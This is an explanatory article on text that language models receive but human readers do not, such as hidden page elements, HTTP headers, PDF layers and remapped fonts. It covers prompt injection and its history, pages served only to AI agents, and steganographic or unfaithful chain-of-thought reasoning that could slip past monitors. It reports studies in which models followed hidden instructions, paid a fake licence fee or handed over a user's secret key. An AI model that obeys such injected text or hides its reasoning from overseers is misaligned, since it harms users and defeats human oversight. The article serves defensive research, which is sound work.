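# Text that means one thing to human readers and another to language models

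## What a person and a language model each receive from the same text

Two-audience text conveys something to a language model that it does not convey to a person reading it in the ordinary way. It occurs on web pages, in documents, in messages between AI systems and in training data for new models. Some of it never appears on a screen, while some is visible but looks like noise or an ordinary paragraph about something else. People write it to manipulate software or to keep software away from their work, and some of it arises unintentionally.

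The difference begins before any question of understanding. A person and a model that "read the same page" often receive different things, because different software prepares the page for each. A small invented example is enough to follow both. The website of a swimming pool has a page whose stored file contains these lines:

```html
<h1>Millbrook Pool</h1>
<p>Open daily from 7 am. Adults £6.</p>
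<p style="display:none">Winter price: adults £4.</p>
<!-- Ask Dana for a better photo -->
<img src="pool.jpg" alt="Two swimmers in an outdoor pool">
```

None of these lines is meant to deceive anyone. The first two are for visitors. The third is the winter price, which the manager hides every spring instead of deleting. The fourth is a comment for the people who maintain the site, and the words in the last line describe the photograph for visitors who cannot see it.

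### The person's path

The file on the server is a sequence of bytes, numbers from 0 to 255, which the browser must first decode into characters. The Unicode Standard assigns each character a number, its code point. The Unicode Consortium's account of the encoding model treats storing that number as a separate, later step. The pound sign in the pool's price has code point 163, and in UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, it is stored as two bytes, 194 and 163. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter that explains the standard's principles, distinguishes characters, which exist only as codes in memory, on disk or in transmission, from glyphs, the shapes that appear on a screen or on paper.

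Rendering turns stored text and styling into those shapes. *Populating the page*, MDN's guide for web developers, divides the browser's work into five steps. The browser sorts the markup into a tree containing the heading, paragraphs and photograph, then builds a second tree from the styling rules. It combines the two into a render tree, works out the size and position of every box, and paints the boxes as pixels. The browser leaves the winter price out of the render tree because its style rule switches off display, so it never computes a position for the price. It does not draw the comment either.

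Other text is displayed, but people can't see it or they misread it. A browser draws white words on a white background, where a reader can't see them. The Unicode Consortium describes a font as defining an arbitrary mapping from characters to glyphs, and nothing in the standard prevents a font from drawing an 8 wherever the file has a 6. Even in an ordinary font, characters from different scripts can look alike but have different codes. For example, the capital P in "Pool" looks like the Cyrillic letter for an R sound.

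A person sees a web page only after the browser has rendered it. A sighted visitor to the pool's page learns that the pool opens at seven and costs £6, and sees a photograph. A blind visitor may learn something slightly different. The browser also builds what MDN describes as an accessibility tree, a version of the content for assistive devices, and a screen reader can use it to read out the photograph's description. So even ordinary reading depends a little on the reader's equipment.

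### The model's path

A language model is a program that computes what text is likely to follow a given stretch of text. Another program fetches and opens the pool's page for it, then commonly performs text extraction, which means pulling the stored words out of the page, often without regard to how a browser would display them. The Unicode Consortium describes styled text as plain text plus added information such as font, size and colour, and a program can always remove those additions. Removing them loses little of value for searching or sorting, but on the Millbrook page they showed that the winter price was not in effect.

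*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes extractors that keep a page's text nodes, the runs of words between the tags, and do not apply the styling. They therefore output white text on a white background, and blocks that the browser would not display, as ordinary text. They drop comments and image descriptions, which are not text nodes. Such an extractor would reduce the Millbrook page to its name, the opening time, the £6 price and the £4 price, with nothing to show that the £4 price is different.

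Models can also receive a page in forms other than extracted text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists markup as well as extracted text among the forms in which pages reach models. A model that receives the full markup also gets the comment, the image description and the style rule, from which it could work out that visitors do not see the £4 price. Some systems supply a screenshot of the finished page, which omits whatever the browser left out. A font that draws an 8 for a 6 would then mislead the model and the visitor alike. Software converts the screenshot into numbers for the model, and these may preserve contrasts too faint for a person to see. A system that supplies both a screenshot and extracted text gives its model two versions of the page, which can conflict.

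| On the Millbrook page | Visitor at a screen | Model with extracted text | Model with full markup | Model with a screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, opening time, £6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Winter price, £4 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Comment about the photo | no | no | yes | no |
| Photograph | the picture | nothing | description and file name | the picture |

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. "Pool" might be one token and "Millbrook" two. (Browser engineers also use "token" for the pieces into which a browser first sorts a file, as in web.dev's *Constructing the Object Model*, but those are different.) *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) describes the next step. Every token has an index in a fixed vocabulary of V entries. The model has an embedding matrix, a table with V rows and d columns, and it replaces the token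 whose index is i with row i, a list of d numbers. The model then works with these numbers. Colour, size and position on the page play no part unless some of the text describes them, but a character with no visible form can still produce tokens.

A model's context window holds the tokens it can take into account at one time, including the user's question and the text of the page. The model uses the whole sequence x₁, …, xₙ to compute the probability that each entry in its vocabulary comes next, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). Software picks one token according to these probabilities and appends it, and the model repeats the computation on the longer sequence. A paragraph of output takes a hundred or more rounds.

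Even when a person and a model receive exactly the same words, those words can affect them differently. The person relies on knowledge of the language to read them, while the model's output depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Training can make that output depend on patterns that no reader would notice or find meaningful.

### From continuing text to carrying out tasks

In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, a model learns the patterns in a very large body of text. A model with only this training might continue a question about swimming prices with three more like it, so developers train it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines fine-tuning as adapting a model after its initial training by training it on additional data, either for a specific task or to make it more useful in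 general. This data could be a few thousand questions, each with a good answer. Reinforcement learning doesn't require example answers. The model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. If someone asks whether three adults can swim at Millbrook for £20, the model might pick out the price, multiply it by three and compare the £18 total with £20. These steps are tokens in the context window, like the rest of the text, so the answer can depend on them. Writing out the steps can make answers more accurate, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it can indicate how the model arrived at its answer.

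An agent is an AI system that uses tools and acts on its surroundings to pursue a goal, with little or no human oversight. An agent that books swimming lessons would open the pool's page, fill in a form and send an email. At each step, the model writes tokens, and the surrounding software runs them as a command and adds the result to the model's context window.

### Instructions and material in one stream

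*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how a language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's questions, retrieved pages and its own reasoning as a single continuous stream of tokens. Developers divide the stream with role tags, which label each passage by its source and indicate how much authority it has. The model should treat text from a tool, such as the contents of a web page, as information and never as instructions to follow.

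Between the tags, however, the model receives the words of a command and the words of a web page in the same form. Zverev and colleagues point out that an ordinary model gives a token the same embedding wherever it occurs. The word "book" therefore starts out as the same row of numbers in a user's request to book a lesson and in a page's advice to book early. The model has to learn during training to infer from context which use calls for action.

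Developers train models to trust some sources of text more than others. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system messages first, followed by developers, users and tools, and describes how reinforcement learning can teach this order. For example, a higher-ranked message might limit the model to answering yes or no, while a lower-ranked message contains an instruction to answer differently. A short script checks whether the reply keeps to the limit, and the result determines the model's reward. The exercises need careful design because a model can also earn rewards by refusing nearly every request. Successful training gives the model a tendency to follow the order, which is weaker than a partition that text could not cross, however it was worded.

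Prompt injection exploits this gap by putting an instruction in material that a model has to process, which the model may follow as if its user had written it. Suppose the manager of Millbrook replaces the winter price with a sentence that tells AI assistants to recommend Millbrook above other pools. A person who asks an assistant to compare the local pools never sees the sentence, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as the question. The sentence would still be a prompt injection if it were in large type at the top of the page. The winter price is hidden from visitors but is not a prompt injection, because it does not tell anyone to do anything.

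The idea of prompt injection dates from 2022. The security company Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), and made its report public on 22 September. By then Riley Goodside had posted examples. The first, posted on 11 September, asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt, which GPT-3 did. The programmer Simon Willison named the problem the next day. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, confirms the sequence and credits the May report to Jon Cefalu.

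The name "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, an older flaw in database applications. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, observed that developers were joining their own instructions to a user's text in one string, as programmers had once done to build commands for SQL databases. An attacker could type a fragment of SQL into a form and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command with a placeholder and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Willison hoped for a language model that would also take instructions and user text as separate inputs. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already did, but injections in the user text still worked. By April 2023, Willison considered this fix extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing model designs.

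At first, people assumed the attacker would be the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system. The attacker instead leaves an instruction where a model is likely to retrieve it, such as on a web page, or sends it in an email that an assistant will process. They compared having such a model process untrusted text to running arbitrary code.

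People disagree about whether the gap can be closed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection gives people false confidence. A database engine handles commands and data differently, and a defence can enforce that difference. A language model only predicts the next token, so there may be no difference to enforce. David C prefers to treat the model as a deputy that outsiders can always confuse, and to limit what it can do.

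Zverev and colleagues try to build the difference between the request and the material into the model's input. Their design splits the embedding of every token in the material into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair a quarter turn, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). "Book" on the web page then starts out as a different row of numbers from "book" in the request. The software has to identify the material in advance, which an email program can do and a general chatbot often cannot. The rotation is a reliable mark where the software applies it correctly, but the model must still learn, through fine-tuning, to respond differently to rotated tokens.

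### Why people check models by reading

Few people can examine a model's weights, which are often billions of numbers. Its instructions and answers are in words, which take no special equipment to read, so reading is the ordinary way to find out what a model was told and what it did in response. A user glances through a document before handing it to an assistant. Where an organisation keeps a human in the loop, someone reviews and approves an agent's proposed action before the system carries it out. A monitor, which may be a person or a second model, reads a model's output, sometimes including its chain of thought, to look for unwanted behaviour. David C advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output.

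A reviewer's judgement of a model's answer can depend on which version of the text they check. Suppose an assistant tells a customer that Millbrook costs £4. A reviewer opens the source page in a browser, finds £6, and concludes that the model made the figure up. The log of what the model received would show where the £4 came from, if the program displaying the log shows every character and the reviewer can tell from the words how they would affect the model.

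## What counts as text with two meanings

Whether a text counts as two-audience text depends on both the person and the model reading it. The winter price on the Millbrook page counts for a visitor who reads the page on a screen and uses an assistant that works from extracted text. It does not count for the manager, who put the price there, or when the assistant receives a screenshot, because the assistant then gets nothing from the price. A text is two-audience text for a particular person and model when the model gets something from it that the person, reading in their ordinary way, does not, and the person would not notice the difference.

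A model "takes" something from a text if its output depends on something in the text, either immediately or, if the text is training data, after training. The model does not have to understand it.

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, and its classical theory compares a suspect message with a known stock of innocent ones. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody has such a stock for a language model's reasoning, because sorting the innocent reasoning from the rest is the problem to be solved. They instead compare a reader who can decode the text with one who cannot, looking at how much better each performs some task with the text than without it. They suggest that a human overseer could be the reader who cannot decode. Two-audience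 text is close to that version of their idea, but broader, since it includes text that nobody encoded.

### Which person and which model

A person's ordinary way of reading is how they read when nothing has made them suspicious. A website visitor looks at the rendered page, a blind visitor listens to a screen reader, and a programmer reads the file, including the comments. Any of them could be more thorough, but a definition that assumed readers open every file and decode every string would exclude almost every case, including text that misleads real users every day.

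People can find more hidden text when they know to look for it. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (2025) tested people on posts with words hidden in their pictures. Its benchmark concerns words that models miss, the reverse of two-audience text, but the human results are still relevant. People who did not know about the words still recognised most of the harmful posts, while those who knew to look for words found at least 95 per cent of them. The two groups were asked different questions, so the warning does not account for the whole gap.

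Researchers who count hidden text have to decide which reader it is hidden from. Khodayari and colleagues, who searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems, chose a visitor using Chrome. Their software loaded each page, waited 30 seconds and inspected the element containing the instruction. It classed the text as hidden if, for example, the letters were no more than a pixel high, another element covered them, or their contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1. The contrast limit is strict, and mid-grey text on white can fall just below it even though most people can read it.

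Whether a text has two meanings depends just as much on which model reads it. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to track coin flips while writing "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Access to this reasoning raised the trained model's accuracy by about 50 percentage points, but a model that had not learned the code gained less than a third as much. Models that had not been trained on the code worked it out more often when the researchers made them reason for longer before answering. The same lines can therefore be two-audience text for one model but not for another, and can become so for a model that reasons for longer.

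### What has to differ, and who has to notice

No two readers take exactly the same things from a text, so the definition is only useful when applied to a particular question. On the Millbrook page, someone who only wants the opening time doesn't need to see the winter price. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues took a model's written reasoning on mathematics and general-knowledge problems and applied Rot13, a simple cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet and leaves numerals alone. A second model could still use the scrambled reasoning to predict the answers almost as well as before, because the numbers were intact. But it became much worse at telling whether the reasoning contained remarks the researchers had inserted, such as "I am in evaluation mode".

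The last clause, that the person would not notice, excludes much of the text that people simply can't read. An English speaker who opens a page in French knows that it has a meaning and that a translator could supply it. A string of apparent noise is different because the reader has no reason to think it means anything. The boundary is least clear for a model's own garbled reasoning. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage of strange word choices by OpenAI's o3 and say that it could be harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning. If the model is using the strange words to encode its reasoning, the passage qualifies, because an overseer notices the words but can't tell whether they have that use.

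A text can have two meanings even if nobody intended it to. The Millbrook manager did not intend the difference, but the £4 price can still mislead a customer. Writers on coded political language disagree about whether intent is necessary. Witten's *The definition and typological model of a dogwhistle* requires conscious or subconscious intent, whereas Saul's *Dogwhistles, political manipulation, and philosophy of language* allows for unintentional cases. Intent matters when deciding on penalties. Google defines cloaking as presenting different content to users and search engines with the aim of manipulating rankings and misleading users. Its spam policies now also cover attempts to manipulate the AI-generated responses in its search results. Purpose may also affect whether concealment is wrong, but a reviewer trying to explain a model's answer needs to know about the £4 price whatever the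 manager intended.

Intent is also hard to establish from the text. Anwar and colleagues measure the advantage that a reader who can decode a text has over one who cannot, but their method cannot distinguish a deliberate code from a passage that the second reader was too weak to follow. They recommend trying several readers of different ability. If even the strongest gain little from the text, a code is the more likely explanation.

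Gaps can also arise in reasoning that looks clear. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people to identify which steps in a model's reasoning influenced later ones, and used counterfactual measurements to establish the right answers. Participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On questions where they largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42 per cent of the time. Participants could presumably understand each sentence but could not tell which ones influenced later steps, so even plain reasoning can be two-audience text for an overseer who needs to know which steps had an effect.

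### Four things a person can lack

The person may not see the text, as with the winter price. They may see it but be unable to parse it, as with a string of jumbled characters that an automated search has found to change a model's behaviour. They may understand all of a paragraph about lane swimming but miss a message that a model can recover from the choice of words. In other cases, the text may contain no hidden message. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from training data that another model produced and that does not mention the trait, so a person could understand every line and learn nothing about the trait.

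| What the person lacks | What closer reading achieves | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Nothing on the screen, everything in the stored file | Show the person what the model receives, or give the model only what the person sees |
| A way to parse it | Reveals something odd, but not its effect | Decode it, reject it, or test how the model responds to it |
| The second meaning | Little, because the first meaning is complete | Reword the text before the model receives it, or compare how different models act on it |
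| Any message at all | Nothing | Find out which model produced the data, and test the model trained on it |

A remedy for one of these gaps can be useless against another. Displaying every stored character would expose the winter price but not the message hidden in the paragraph about lane swimming, whose characters are all visible already. Rewording that paragraph might destroy the message, although Anwar and colleagues cite codes that survive paraphrasing. Rewording the winter price would only produce another sentence saying that adults pay £4. A filter that rejects strange-looking text could stop the jumbled string but would let through both the price and the paragraph.

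Some texts combine gaps. For example, an attacker could put an encoded instruction in the comments in a page's source code. A visitor would not see it, and a programmer who opened the file would see it but would have to decode it to read it.

A Google DeepMind paper, described in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, instead sorts attacks on AI agents by their target: perception, reasoning, memory, action, the dynamics among several agents, or the human supervisor. This helps an engineer decide which component to protect, but it is less helpful to a supervisor who is looking at a page and wants to know what they might be missing. It also doesn't cover accidents like the winter price.

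### Text for machines that people can also read

Site owners have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically, which parts of a site to leave alone. Under the IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the 2022 internet standard for these files, compliance is voluntary and the rules do not authorise or block access. The file is written for machines and few visitors know it exists, but it is not two-audience text, because anyone can open it in a browser and read what a crawler reads.

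Some site owners now put similar requests in HTTP headers, the lines that a server sends ahead of a page. Khodayari and colleagues found 6,535 instructions in a header field named X-AI. Browsers receive these headers but do not display them, so visitors see no sign of the instructions. This is two-audience text even when the instruction is a reasonable request not to train on the page.

Descriptions for screen readers are harder to classify. In an example from Stanford University IT's *Screen Reader Only Content*, a button displays "Add to Cart" while a screen reader announces "Add to Cart Diet Soda". If a sighted shopper can see which product the button belongs to, the extra words give a listener the same information. WebAIM's *Invisible Content Just for Screen Reader Users* reserves the technique for rare cases where something is apparent visually but might not be to a listener. Google's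 policy exempts text that only screen readers can access if its purpose is to help the people using them.

The same labels can create one, however. According to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers FAQ*, the agent in its Atlas browser uses them to interpret a page's structure and controls. If the shop changed the label to "Add to Cart Diet Soda, the healthiest choice", the agent and a blind shopper using a screen reader would both receive an advertisement that a sighted shopper could not see.

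A visible sentence addressed to AI assistants falls outside the definition, because a human reader can see it and foresee what an assistant that obeyed it would do. Khodayari and colleagues classed 2,499 instructions as challenges meant to expose automated visitors, often in sign-up pages, forums and application forms. A typical one tells any AI system reading the form to include a particular word in its response. Such an instruction is a prompt injection even when applicants can see it, and it would also be two-audience text if it were in white type on a white page.

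### Text whose readers know what they are missing

A customer who signs up for swimming lessons without reading the small print may learn less than an assistant that processes all of it, but the customer knows it is there and could read it with more effort. Similarly, most people can tell that source code is a program they would need help to understand, and programmers normally read the comments as well as the code.

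Base64 is a standard way of writing any data with 64 common characters. It has no key, so free software can decode it at once. People who recognise it know that it contains something, but to others it looks like the junk characters that often turn up in emails and web files, and they will probably scroll past. A base64 message that a model can decode is therefore two-audience text only for people who don't recognise it.

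Dogwhistles, such as coded political phrases, come closest to two-audience text, but both audiences are usually human. Witten describes a dogwhistle as a message with at least two plausible interpretations, one meant for a select group and concealed from the wider public. Dogwhistles also appear outside politics, as in Subaru advertisements with signals for lesbian buyers. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) explains that speakers can deny the coded meaning by pointing to the literal one, and that the code can't be detected from the form of the words alone.

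A language model may understand a coded word as insiders do or miss its meaning as outsiders do. *ToxiFrench* (2025) gives the example of "Suédois" ("Swedes"), which some French internet users write as a sarcastic substitute for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent, partly to get past automated filters. GPT-4o-mini explained a message containing the word as a comparison of prices. A French speaker from outside those circles would probably have made the same mistake, so the message would have meant the same thing to both. A model that had learned the usage from its training data would read the message differently from that speaker, and could respond to an insult that its user had not noticed.

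### Encryption, watermarks and unfaithful reasoning

Encryption hides what a message says but usually not that a message exists. A model without the key understands no more of the encrypted text than a person does. If a model has the key, or has learned a cipher in training, its overseer can see the text but can't read it, so this case belongs in the same category as the jumbled string.

A watermark in AI-generated text is a statistical pattern, such as a slight preference for certain words, that lets a detector identify the text later. Readers don't notice it, but it is meant for a detection program and normally conveys only where the text came from. If a model trained on watermarked text took on the same preferences, the text would qualify as training data that passes on a trait without mentioning it.

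A chain of thought can also misstate the model's reasons. Suppose an assistant recommends Millbrook because of a hidden instruction but writes that the opening hours suit the user. The explanation doesn't contain the real reason, so it would mislead a second model as much as the user. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) calls such reasoning unfaithful and distinguishes it from three behaviours that do put something extra in the text. In steganographic messaging, a model hides information it already has inside innocent-looking text. In encoded reasoning, it works through a problem in a form people cannot read, without disguising that fact. In steganographic reasoning, it works through one problem inside text that appears to be about another. Anwar and colleagues use the last two terms interchangeably, but an overseer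 can see that encoded reasoning is unreadable and gets no such warning of steganographic reasoning.

The distinction affects how much an overseer can conclude from a chain of thought that shows nothing suspicious. A model can make a simple choice without writing down its real reason, so it can give a false one. But some tasks are too long for a model to complete without writing out intermediate steps. Schulz and colleagues argue that if those steps are missing from the chain of thought, the overseer can infer that the model is not doing the task, unless it is reasoning steganographically.

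## Text that is in a page or document but not on the screen

The manager of Millbrook hid the winter price with a single style rule, but the words stayed in the file. Someone who wants to give an AI system words that visitors won't see can use the same rule, or put the words in a header, a font or a separate copy of the page. The method affects which models receive the words and where a suspicious visitor would have to look for them.

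### Headers, comments and metadata

A web server's reply consists of HTTP headers and a body, which holds the page. Browsers ignore any header they don't recognise, so a site owner can invent one and write a sentence in it. The sentence won't appear in the page's source, which shows only the body, although the developer tools in most browsers list the headers. Text extractors usually work from the body too, so a model receives the sentence only if the program that fetched the page passes on the headers as well.

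A page's source can include comments, in the markup or in scripts, and metadata, such as the description that appears when someone shares a link. Many sites also include a block of JSON-LD, a format for listing facts about a page, such as a product's name and price, under standard labels. Site owners write these blocks for search engines, and browsers do not display them. Software that gathers facts for an AI system may well keep them, because a labelled price is easier to use than one in the middle of a paragraph.

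### Hidden elements and unreadable type

Styling can hide ordinary page text in many ways. A style rule can switch off the text's display, as at Millbrook, move it far off the left of the screen, shrink it to a pixel, make it transparent or give it the colour of the background. A designer can also cover it with a picture. A simple extractor still copies the hidden words. To leave them out, it would have to render the page as a browser does. A shortcut, such as dropping every element whose display is off, would also remove the menus and collapsed answers that visitors open with a click.

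In September 2026, Saxton tried several of these methods on an invented council page about bin collections. The page gave the price of a subscription as £52 and contained six instructions to AI systems, including one to email out configuration files and one to tell the user that the subscription was free. The program that extracted the page's text for the model dropped two of the instructions, one in a comment and one in an image description. The other four reached the model along with the collection days. Visitors to the page could also see one of those four.

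### Layers in PDFs and Office files

A PDF stores the look of its text separately from the letters it stands for. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains that the file holds a code for each character, and the font holds a drawing for each code. A separate table can match each code to a letter so that people can search the document, copy from it or use a screen reader. A viewer displays the drawings, while a text extractor uses the table to find the letters. The PDF standard does not require the drawings and the table to agree.

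A PDF can also contain text set in a drawing mode that leaves the letters invisible. Scanning software uses this mode to put searchable words behind the picture of a page, but an author can use it for any words. An extractor that ignores the mode returns the hidden words along with the visible ones. The problem predates current language models. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) cites PDF Mirage, an earlier demonstration in which people and online services got different content from the same PDF.

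Liu and Ming made 25 one-page PDFs, each with a different mismatch between the text displayed and the text extracted, and ran them through 16 PDF tools. Some of the PDFs contained invisible text, while others relied on fonts or the order of columns. Ten of the tools both display pages and extract text, and even the most consistent of these, Adobe Acrobat, produced a mismatch on nine files. In March 2026, Liu and Ming tested fuller versions of the PDFs on seven commercial AI services. Every service answered from the extracted text for at least 12 of the 25 mismatches, and GPT-5.4 did so for 21.

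The result depended on the product as well as the model. None of the mismatches misled Gemini's web chat in documents of up to 80 pages, but 21 did in a document of 120 pages. The service had apparently switched from reading images of the pages to reading extracted text, without notifying the user.

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files have still more places for such text. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) examines ten widely used extractors and identifies 19 kinds of content that the normal view leaves out but at least one extractor passes on, including hidden rows, speaker notes and text beyond the edge of a slide. Most such content has an innocent use, so its presence is poor evidence that anyone meant to deceive. In a sample of 2,229 files from public collections, 7 per cent of the Word documents contained hidden text and 71 per cent of the presentations contained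 speaker notes.

### Fonts that draw one letter for another

Fonts can mislead readers of web pages too. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, describe how TrueType, a common font format, finds the shape for a character. It adds an offset to the character's code, and the sum is the position of the shape in the font:

shape number = character code + offset

The code for 6 is 54 and the code for 8 is 56. With an offset of −28, the font draws them with shapes 26 and 28. If someone edits the font so that 6 alone has an offset of −26, its shape becomes 54 − 26 = 28, and the browser draws an 8 wherever the file has a 6. Visitors to Millbrook would then see a price of £8, while an extractor, which does not use the font, would return £6.

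If a font alters enough letters, a stored instruction can appear on the page as an unrelated sentence. A search for invisible text would miss it, because every character is visible. Readers could expose the instruction by copying the sentence into another program or comparing the displayed page with the extracted text, but few have a reason to try. Xiong and colleagues also checked their altered fonts with 60 antivirus products, and none flagged them.

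### Pages served only to AI visitors

All the methods so far put the hidden words in something that a visitor could inspect. A site can avoid this by sending AI agents a different page. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) lists signs that a server can use to recognise an agent. The agent may give its name in the request, as some companies' agents do, or connect from an address that belongs to a data centre. The software that drives its browser often sets a property that scripts on the page can check. The agent may also fill in a form instantly, without moving the mouse. The server sends the ordinary page to everyone else, including security scanners.

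Zychlinski built a small site that showed people documentation for programmers but sent agents a page that required a secret key from the user's computer before it would show the documentation. The coding assistant Cursor supplied the key with all three models tried, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One page and three models from 2025 can't show how often agents in general would do so. The method does defeat the usual check of opening the address in a browser and reading the source, because the browser receives the version for people. Only a record of what the agent received would contain the request for the key.

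### How many pages contain hidden instructions

Hidden instructions are rare on the public web. Khodayari and colleagues published the largest count in April 2026. They collected phrases from known attacks, such as demands to disregard earlier instructions, and swapped in synonyms to make a list of 3,963 phrases. They searched for these in pages from 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

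The search produced 27,860 matches, and 57 per cent of them were false. Tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases as actual injections, so two reviewers grouped similar matches and judged whether each text worked as an instruction to a model or only discussed one. They accepted matches in headers without this step because they assumed such phrases have no ordinary use there. The assumption is reasonable, but about half of all the instructions they confirmed depend on it.

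After this sorting, 12,075 instructions remained, on 9,676 pages:

9,676 pages ÷ 1,200 million pages ≈ 8 pages per million

This is about one page in 124,000. The pages came from 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample (a host is roughly a website), so a few sites with an instruction on every page account for much of the total.

The full collection has 15,387 instructions because Khodayari and colleagues also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that index machines connected to the internet. They retrieved only entries that matched their phrases, so these extra cases can't be used to calculate a rate.

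| Where the instruction was | Number |
|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 |
| JSON-LD and other structured data | 1,996 |
| Comments | 675 |
| Page metadata | 221 |
| Page text, hidden by styling | 2,703 |
| Page text, visible | 236 |
| Page text, gone or unreachable when checked | 1,669 |

The first four rows, which make up 70 per cent of the total, are places whose contents a browser does not display on the page. Styling hid 92 per cent of the instructions that were in the page text and still there in January 2026. The most common method was low contrast between the text and its background, followed by covering the text with something else. Site operators wrote about four-fifths of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample. Most of the rest were in material that other people had posted, such as job advertisements.

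Few of the instructions were original. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95 per cent of cases. The most common, with 3,504 copies, is a request for the model to return random numbers. Another, a request to repeat a fixed phrase forever, appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts in the full collection. The totals therefore reflect how far a few texts have spread more than how many people have thought of the idea. The instructions also tend to stay in place, and of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 per cent already had an instruction then.

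Khodayari and colleagues classified the instructions by purpose, and an instruction could have more than one. They counted 8,894 that tried to disrupt a model's work, nearly all by asking for nonsense. Another 4,093 tried to protect personal or copyrighted material, 3,096 tried to expose automated visitors, and 1,521 promoted a product, page or person. Only 13 tried to steal data. The purpose of 2,632 was unclear. The study classifies disruption as offensive, but many of the nonsense requests look like attempts to spoil a page for companies that collect training data. One is a request for random numbers followed by a declaration that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their intellectual property. On this evidence, ordinary users of an assistant are seldom the intended victims.

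Google published its own scan on 23 April 2026, also using Common Crawl. Its researchers searched for familiar phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each suspicious passage fit the rest of the page, and had people review the results. Again, most of the initial matches came from papers, blog posts and articles about prompt injection.

Google's categories differ from those of Khodayari and colleagues. Some instructions were pranks that asked assistants to change their tone, and some were helpful requests to add context to a summary. Others promoted a business in search results or tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by sending them to a page that produces endless text. Google counted two kinds as malicious, attempts to steal data and attempts to cause destruction, such as a command to delete every file on the user's machine. It found few attempts at theft, all crude, and thought the destructive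 command was unlikely to work.

Malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the rise could mean a few extra pages or many. If malicious instructions are as clustered as the ones Khodayari and colleagues found, one operator could cause such a rise by copying a template across a large site.

Both scans probably undercount, and they miss many of the same things because they searched the same archive, Common Crawl, for similar phrases. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages behind a login. Neither scan would reliably find unusual wording or a page that a site serves only to agents. They would also miss the winter price and a deliberately false price, because neither price contains an instruction.

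### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked. They chose 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. They counted a trial as compliance if the model followed the instruction on the page instead of the request for a summary.

| Form of the page | Complied | No usable answer |
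|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML markup | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw reply, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models given plain text complied most often, in 8 per cent of trials. The other groups complied in 2.4 to 3.4 per cent of trials when given plain text.

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference between the forms to the markup. Markup identifies a sentence as part of a comment or hidden element, whereas in plain text the same sentence looks like part of the article. Markup also makes the page longer, and many runs failed because the page did not fit into the model's context window. These failures explain little of the difference, since excluding them raises the rate for HTML only from 1.1 to about 1.4 per cent. The true effect may even be larger than the table suggests, because plain text would normally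 omit instructions in headers or comments, so the model could not follow them.

The closed models, GPT-5.4 and one from ByteDance, pointed out the instruction in 25 per cent of trials, and the small models did so in 5 per cent. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it. Saxton's agents did better with the bin page. They gave the correct price by all three routes Saxton tried, and listed the four instructions they received as untrusted text. Saxton still relies on separate software that stops an agent from writing, sending or running anything once it has read a page.

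*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report by the security company Zscaler, describes a more effective page, which posed as the documentation for a Python library. Text far off the screen and a JSON-LD block both stated that the programmer needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and gave a way to pay. Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in an environment without real money. Four models paid: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

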